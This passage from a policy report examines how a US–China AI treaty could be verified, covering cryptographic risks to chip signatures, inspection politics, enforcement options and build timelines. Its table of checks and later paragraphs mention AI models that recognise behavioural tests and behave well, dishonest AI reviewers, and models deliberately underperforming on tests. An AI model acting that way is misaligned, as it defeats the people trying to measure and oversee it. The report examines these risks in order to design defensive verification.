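where P is the ability to build weapons unnoticed and D is the ability to detect the attempt. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the searcher is ahead. These are abstract scores, meant to structure the discussion rather than predict anything. The important assumption is that P grows smoothly, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. D grows in jumps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

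As a simplified example, suppose P rises by 10 points a year and D by 20 points every four years. The hider draws level after three years, falls behind in the fourth, when the searcher improves, and draws level again in the fifth. By the eighth year, the searcher is behind even after a second improvement. A verifier that updates its methods only after a failure would spend much of its time catching up.

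AI already helps searchers too. Allison and Herzog describe how the organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and how intelligence agencies look for suspicious patterns in trade and shipping records. However, long approval procedures and disputes over sovereignty can keep a promising method out of use for years. Automated analysis of satellite pictures is also still difficult when a state disguises its sites.

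The balance between attacker and defender will probably differ from one check to another. An attacker with a good bug-finding system has many possible flaws to exploit in a data centre's millions of lines of code. If a meter runs only a few thousand lines, the defender has a realistic chance of finding every flaw and proving that none remain. AI can forge a camera feed, but it can't stop 100,000 running chips from giving off heat. It might, however, find a training method that needs only a thousand chips, and a site of that size is already hard to spot. Verifiers should therefore keep their own equipment small and simple, and expect the smallest detectable violation to become more dangerous over time.

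### The refuted hypothesis and the treaty's cryptography

Simple equipment still depends on cryptography, which needs certain mathematical problems to be hard. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a well-known assumption about one such problem, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions on n yes-or-no variables can all hold at once. According to the hypothesis, every method needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, gives the main part of the new algorithm's running time as

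2^(constant × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

As n grows, this eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any c, but the improvement is very slow. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the exponent for a million variables is still 97 per cent of n. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the algorithm will never beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

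The refutation doesn't break the cryptography used in verification. The hypothesis concerned the hardest cases of a problem as it grows without limit, whereas treaty verification depends on typical keys of a fixed size being hard to break. The greater risk is that AI finds better attacks on particular schemes. Hash functions look safer from such attacks than digital signatures do.

Hash commitments depend on hash functions such as SHA-256. To cheat, a prover would need two records with the same hash, one incriminating and one harmless. It could then send the first through the network tap and later show the auditors the second. The standard way to find such a pair for SHA-256 takes about 2^128 attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

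A mathematical shortcut for breaking hash functions seems unlikely. They scramble data in a deliberately messy way, and *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) notes that few people expect a breakthrough to threaten them. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) considers public-key methods, which include digital signatures, easier targets because they have far more mathematical structure. But the cryptographer Matthew Green fears that AI will vastly outperform people at attacking both the messy and the structured kinds of cipher, according to *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026). Schneier has more faith in the wide safety margins that designers leave.

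Chip attestation and location checks depend on digital signatures, and many signature schemes use elliptic curves. An attacker who could solve the underlying problem, called the discrete logarithm, could work out a chip's secret key from its public one. Researchers in Bochum have used the October refutation to build a new method for this. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, gives its running time for b-bit curves as

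2^(constant × b ÷ (log b)^(1/4))

The older method takes about 2^(b/2) operations, or 2^128 for P-256, a common 256-bit curve. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the new method would need about 2^152, and it would be faster only for keys longer than 65,536 bits. On 30 November, the Japanese technology executive Satoru Kanno examined a related method in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Has ECDSA really been broken?"; ECDSA is a signature scheme that uses elliptic curves). Kanno found that one step alone would take far longer than the usual attack on P-256, so the paper gave no reason to lower the curve's security estimate, although faster variants remained possible.

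Two days later, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. But the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move quickly to newer methods and to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones. Experts disagree about what this implies:

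- SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) infers that some curves are no longer strong enough. Since the NSA still accepts RSA, an older method based on factoring large numbers, AI has probably made no progress on factoring.
- Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, heard from a source that someone had broken P-256. To cryptographers, this means that it is weaker than they expected, and not necessarily that anyone can exploit it.
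- Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already favoured the same larger curve and RSA.

Hurst argues that, either way, the practical response is to move to newer methods and make it easy to change them again. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise treats the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. Changing algorithms is harder for AI chips than for websites, because the manufacturer builds the secret key into the chip. If a chip supports only one signature scheme and someone breaks it, the chip's owner could forge its reports and location. New chips should therefore support several schemes.

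Replacement schemes carry risks too. Schneier points out that people have studied post-quantum schemes, which aim to resist future quantum computers, for much less time than the old ones. Anthropic's November papers included a new quantum attack on two of NIST's post-quantum standards, but Martin reports that it would take far more than 2^1000 operations. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. The panel of cryptographers that reviewed Anthropic's work recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. If a chip signed each report in two unrelated ways, a forger would have to break both.

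One of the two could be a signature built entirely from hash functions, a type NIST standardized in 2024. The verifier already relies on hash functions for its commitments, so this would add little to what it has to trust. These signatures are slow to produce, which would make location checks less precise, so they would be better suited to a weekly usage report.

Zero-knowledge proofs may also need changes. Many compact ones use a type of elliptic-curve cryptography that the NSA told operators to check for, though others rely only on hash functions.

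AI companies also created a diplomatic problem by telling the American government about their discoveries before the public learned the details. That is a responsible way to handle a security flaw, but it gives China reason to suspect that Washington knows how to forge signatures that everyone else still trusts. Rivals could each choose one of the two schemes, so that neither has to rely on the other's advice.

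### Which checks depend least on outthinking the system?

The table orders the main checks roughly from those that depend least on outthinking the system to those that depend most.

| Check | What could defeat it | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chips without power, under joint guard | Hidden power, dummy chips or a copy running elsewhere | Its guards and the count of chips |
| Chip inventory | People who divert chips or falsify records | Inspectors and factory records |
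| Verifier's own power meter | Forbidden work that draws the same power as permitted work | A simple instrument and its reference readings |
| Network taps and random reruns | Results that leave by another route, or two records with the same hash | The hash function and the sealed facility |
| Signed reports from chips | A stolen key, a firmware flaw or a broken signature scheme | The manufacturer, the firmware and the cryptography |
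| AI review of code and records | Code that the reviewer misunderstands, or a dishonest reviewer | Another AI model |
| Behavioural tests | A model that recognises the test and behaves well | The model's behaviour outside the test |

The checks at the top also address the simplest questions. An unplugged chip isn't computing, and an inventory of chips gives an upper limit on what their owner could compute. Neither can show that a running system is safe, which the checks at the bottom try to do. If a system may outthink its checkers, the most reliable checks are therefore those that confirm nobody has built it or is running it.

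The sceptic's third premise becomes more plausible as AI systems do more of the work of writing logs, designing chips and programming instruments. This is the main reason to act before a system exists that could outthink its checkers. Until then, the parties can complete an inventory, build simple meters and archive compilers that no later system could have influenced. They can also store hashes of the inspection software in both capitals, so that they can detect later changes.

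Waiting has two advantages, since better AI could produce better tools and the parties would know more about the danger before giving up useful technology. The first advantage is weaker because existing models can already help to secure a verifier's software, as Anthropic's 123 libraries show, and a pause would leave time to use those models.

Nobody knows how much training would produce a system that can deceive its checkers. A low test score wouldn't show that a model is safe, because the model may be deliberately underperforming. The parties would therefore need a safety margin. If they thought the danger began at around 10^26 FLOP of training but might be wrong by a factor of 100, they would have to stop at 10^24 and give up any harmless models in between.

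## Would governments accept these checks and act on what they show?

Better instruments help only if governments let inspectors in. A government that agreed to inspections would open its most valuable data centres to a rival, and if the inspectors found evidence of a violation, other governments would have to decide whether to act on it. States have rarely accepted such arrangements even for ordinary weapons.

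### Why arms control is rare

An arms race is expensive, and a deal to limit arms could leave both sides with the same balance of power for less money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom make such deals because inspections often reveal too much. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect. A deal has to be transparent enough to deter cheating but still safe for the state that opens up, and sometimes no level of access satisfies both conditions.

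In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches for it. If the discounting of future benefits is left out, the first state keeps the deal only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. G is how much better off a successful cheat is than a punished one. S is the two states' combined gain from the deal compared with its collapse. It is also the most the watcher can offer as a reward for honesty.

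Suppose λ is 10 per cent, G is 60, k is 1 and S is 10. The temptation on the right is then 5, so τ, the chance of detection, has to be at least 44 per cent. If satellites and spies detect only 30 per cent of efforts, the deal needs inspections. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own state in a conflict, so the deal has to offer that state more to keep it from leaving. As a rough illustration, if this uses up 2 of the 10 units of S, the required chance of detection rises to 58 per cent. If it uses up 6, even certain detection is not enough.

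Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three historical cases. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor on its own.

Secret AI projects may be harder to control than the weapons in the model, which assumes that everyone learns immediately when secret arming succeeds. A state could keep a superintelligent system secret for months. If nobody noticed a success, the required chance of detection in the example would rise from 44 to 56 per cent, even without any leaks.

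### What an inspector would learn in a data centre

How much secret information an inspection exposes depends partly on the technology. Daley cites work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biotechnology. A silo has one purpose, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. A large data centre is nearly as visible as a silo, but its chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military planners on the same day.

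Model weights are the easiest secret for the party being checked to protect, because a sealed facility that reports only pass or fail reveals far too little for anyone to reconstruct a model. Amodo calls the general approach structured transparency. The parties agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check, and the party being checked keeps its weights, data and test questions secret.

Trade secrets leak more easily. Even reports that don't name experiments may show how often a laboratory starts one, and a record of chip failures shows how reliable a country's computing is. Daley points out that an analyst could combine these details with satellite pictures, job advertisements and purchases, and that a rival could search the stored data again years later with better AI. So technology that improves monitoring does not always make arms control easier, as *Better Monitoring and Better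 Spying* (2021) explains.

Military work is the hardest to protect, because even its existence and timing may be secret. A check that hides every detail of a computation may still reveal that the chips at a certain site were busy on a certain night. Reporting the results a month late would make them of little use for predicting a military operation, but a month is long enough for a thousand H100s to reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The delay would be acceptable under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because a run of that size takes much longer. If military sites were excluded altogether, they would be the obvious place to hide a covert project.

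Daley therefore wants the inspected state to be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore what they happen to see. Daley also wants testers to measure how much information leaks when someone asks many questions and combines the answers. Researchers have measured such leaks in six small tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works for a whole system facing a hostile government.

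Daley also describes a cycle that technology can slow but not break. Fear of spying leads a state to allow less access, less access leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics is such a problem only because openness is usually dangerous. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, sees politics as more of an obstacle in its own right. Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always point to the conditions that most favoured cheating and call any remaining risk unacceptable. If Daley is right, some opponents would reject even a check that leaked no secrets.

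### Who would do the inspecting?

Each state could send its own inspectors, as the United States and Russia did under New START. These inspectors would have the strongest reason to search thoroughly, but also to spy.

A joint body might limit the spying. In Daley's test case, a secretariat that both states govern receives narrow reports of chip use, compares them with the chip inventory and asks for access when something looks wrong. But its two halves may disagree about a visit. Giving each state a veto would let a cheat block inspections, while letting each order as many visits as it likes would allow it to harass an honest rival. A yearly quota of visits that neither side can refuse would limit both problems, though the parties would have to haggle over the number, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

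An international agency would give the other countries that host chips and cloud services a say in decisions. The United States and China would lead the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose, but other countries could join. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* leaves open what powers such an institution should have, how it should make decisions and how nations should share control of it. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has suggested tracking compute first and moving later to checks built into hardware. The board's brief also discusses jointly operated data centres, where neither side would have to enter the other's buildings. These would suit shared civilian projects better than secret military ones.

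### After an alarm

Once a check suggests a violation, the parties have several possible responses.

| Response | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Clears up faulty meters and mislabelled work | Gives a cheat time to hide evidence |
| Challenge inspection | Produces direct evidence from the suspected site | The host may delay or refuse |
| Sanctions | Make cheating more expensive | Work slowly and hurt both economies |
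| Shutdown of declared chips | Stops work at known sites quickly | Leaves hidden chips running |
| Force | Destroys a site that the verifier has located | Could start a war |

Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other side's market. A temporary pause would be a sensible early step. If a site has 20,000 H100s that cost $30,000 each and last four years, a week's pause wastes about $3 million of hardware time. The other side could repay that if the suspicion proved false. A pause would cost more if customers depended on the chips, but it would still be much easier to reverse than sanctions.

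Chip sanctions have lost some of their force because the United States already withholds its best chips from China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that there were few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced NVIDIA chip that China may buy with a licence. Broader trade sanctions would hurt more, but a government might hesitate to damage its own economy over an ambiguous meter reading.

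A government with firm evidence that another state has cheated may also keep quiet. Coe and Vaynman mention research by Carnegie and Carson on this dilemma. Publishing the evidence can encourage others to cheat and make future violations harder to detect, for example by exposing the spy who supplied it.

Coe and Vaynman's model treats invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and a renewed arms race as equivalent, since a state that uses any of them accepts losses to stop the other side from gaining power. Between nuclear-armed states, these options carry very different risks. A strike on a data centre might be less dangerous than letting someone finish a superintelligent system, but a government would have to be confident of this, and trust its evidence, before taking the risk.

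### Computers within the other side's reach

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make a shutdown easier to enforce by placing each side's newest computers within the other's reach. If one state broke the deal, the other could disable many of its chips without attacking deep inside the violator's territory. Neither state would have to rely on sanctions, or on a threat to start racing again, which might be too dangerous to carry out.

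The arrangement would become more effective as states bought more chips. If the world's stock doubled every year and all new chips went to exposed sites, three-quarters of the stock would be at those sites after two years. Supporters can also point out that nuclear powers already live with being vulnerable to one another, and that losing a data centre is far less terrible than losing a city.

Hidden chips are a serious problem for this idea, though. In the plan's covert-project scenario, China's hidden chips amount to only about half a per cent of those used openly for research. But if each side destroyed the other's exposed chips after a breach, the hidden ones could become a large share of what was left. The victim would need enough older chips at home to stay ahead of the cheat, or a way to disable the cheat's chips without losing its own.

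States that can reach each other's data centres can also attack them for other reasons. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, either side might disable the other's computers before its own were hit. A false alarm could have the same result, so it would be safer to cut the power than to destroy the machines. A state close enough to disable a data centre may also be close enough to spy on it or seize its contents, which brings back the problem of openness. The side with more new chips would expose more of them, so the United States might think the arrangement favours China.

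### Who keeps the lead?

Even with perfect checks, governments would still have to agree on what limits to set. Suppose American companies have trained models with up to 10^27 FLOP and Chinese companies with up to 10^26. Holding each side to its present level would preserve the tenfold gap, while letting both go up to 10^27 would allow China to close it. Inspectors could check either rule with the same methods, so better methods would not help governments choose between them.

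Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* draws on the economist Thomas Schelling to describe a conflict in arms control generally between the shared benefits of cooperation and each party's wish for the best possible terms. Both sides have to be seriously open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it. Daley agrees that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and adds that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring.

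The prospect of good verification can affect whether governments are open to a deal. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A state that wants restraint would then have less reason to fear being the only one to hold back. Tension need not rule out a deal either, since an analysis in War on the Rocks, an American security publication, found that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

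In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must aim for a mutual deal and be prepared to threaten throttling if China refuses. Most obviously, it could throttle China's supply of chips and the equipment to make them. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. If so, the threat still has some force.

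This proposal takes China's interests into account, but threats may confirm its suspicion that the real aim is to hold it back. Chinese leaders would also need to believe that the pressure would end if they signed, but a later American administration might restore it. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Rhodium Group describes American policy as caught between making deals over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects a mix of the two. Such a mix would make it hard for Chinese negotiators to tell what the United States was offering.

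### Pressure to slow down, and the answer from Washington

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By mid-September it had nearly 1,400 signatures, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Singer considers verification tools essential to pacing development but calls the science behind them "nascent".

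Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September with a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Anthropic committed only to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits.

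These proposals are much milder than MIRI's draft treaty. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls in place. That combination would help preserve the American lead, so Goldstein and Salib's objection applies to it. Embedding evaluators could still be useful practice for international inspections, although a company that invites its own evaluators is much easier to inspect than a hostile state.

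The American government has not accepted limits on the pace of development. Leicht reported in September that President Trump was not interested in the companies' idea. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Trump again opposed global regulation of AI at the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). However, Amodei notes that a White House accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, so the government does not resist every form of outside checking.

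### What Trump and Xi agreed

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes talks between the US and Chinese governments on AI safety as an important result of the Beijing summit in May. It adds that rivalry over hardware, talent and military uses leaves any such talks vulnerable to concerns about intent, access and verification. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he and Trump agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. The channel could help at the clarification stage after an alarm, but it gives neither side any right to inspect.

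According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions "minimum guardrails", but neither Bessent nor Xinhua describes any limit on chips, training or research, or any verification system.

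The promise that humans will decide on military attacks would be very hard to verify. A person may approve an attack in seconds on the advice of an AI system, and a signed record would not show whether that person had made a real decision. The promise may still matter as a shared rule, but it would not help either government find out whether the other is building superintelligence.

Three days before the meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) found that the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the meeting. The leaders plan to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

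### How China sees it

Chinese officials reject the American calls for a slowdown but do not reject cooperation on safety. In September the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper good global governance of AI. Qi's article, in the state-run *Global Times*, also quotes the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who thinks American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, sees the debate as an example of American zero-sum thinking but wants the major economies to coordinate.

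These suspicions are understandable, since Amodei followed his September essay with a second one defending export controls. They may also reflect a different reading of history. When an American columnist mentioned Cold War nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union", according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026).

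Some Chinese experts favour verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong supports tests that outsiders can repeat, records that show any tampering, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Leicht and Singer suggest that China's official position may soften if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

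On 24 November, researchers from both countries jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how to turn general goals into specific, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, these roughly mean checks by people, by mathematical or other technical proof, and by hardware and data centres. The paper also considers how the two countries could develop tools that both trust.

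The paper commits neither government to anything. Shih and colleagues stress that some methods are more developed than others, and that acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. Still, the project shows that Chinese and American experts can work on the details together while their governments disagree about the overall deal.

### How long would a working system take?

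Estimates depend on which part of the system they cover and on how much effort they assume.

| Part of the system | Time needed | Grounds for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Less than a year | No new hardware needed |
| Demonstration of a secure gateway for one AI server | A few months | Engineers' estimate for a small team |
| Checks on declared data centres | A few years | Existing hardware, plus devices that engineers can build without a breakthrough |
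| AI chips with new built-in checks, in wide use | 5.5 to 8 years | Development, then replacement of older chips |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the third estimate, assumes serious effort but makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It found that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others need major investment in new equipment. Checking AI inside weapons would face much greater political barriers than checking data centres.

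These estimates are all expert judgments, since nobody has yet built a complete verification system for a treaty. AI can now write and verify software much faster than people could when experts made some of these estimates, which may shorten the work. It will do less to speed up building chip factories, testing seals against professional burglars, or persuading two security services to approve the same device.

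Daley recommends short rounds of joint testing that could begin unofficially, before governments settle their positions. Companies could also practise by testing each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

It is unclear whether governments would use a finished system. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that there is no consensus on how much tested, ready-to-use tools would change political decisions. Cankaya also argues that people see an AI arms race as inevitable in large part because such tools are lacking. Building them costs little compared with the data centres they would monitor. If a serious incident changed minds in Washington and Beijing, a system that takes several years to build would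 come too late unless someone had already started work on it.
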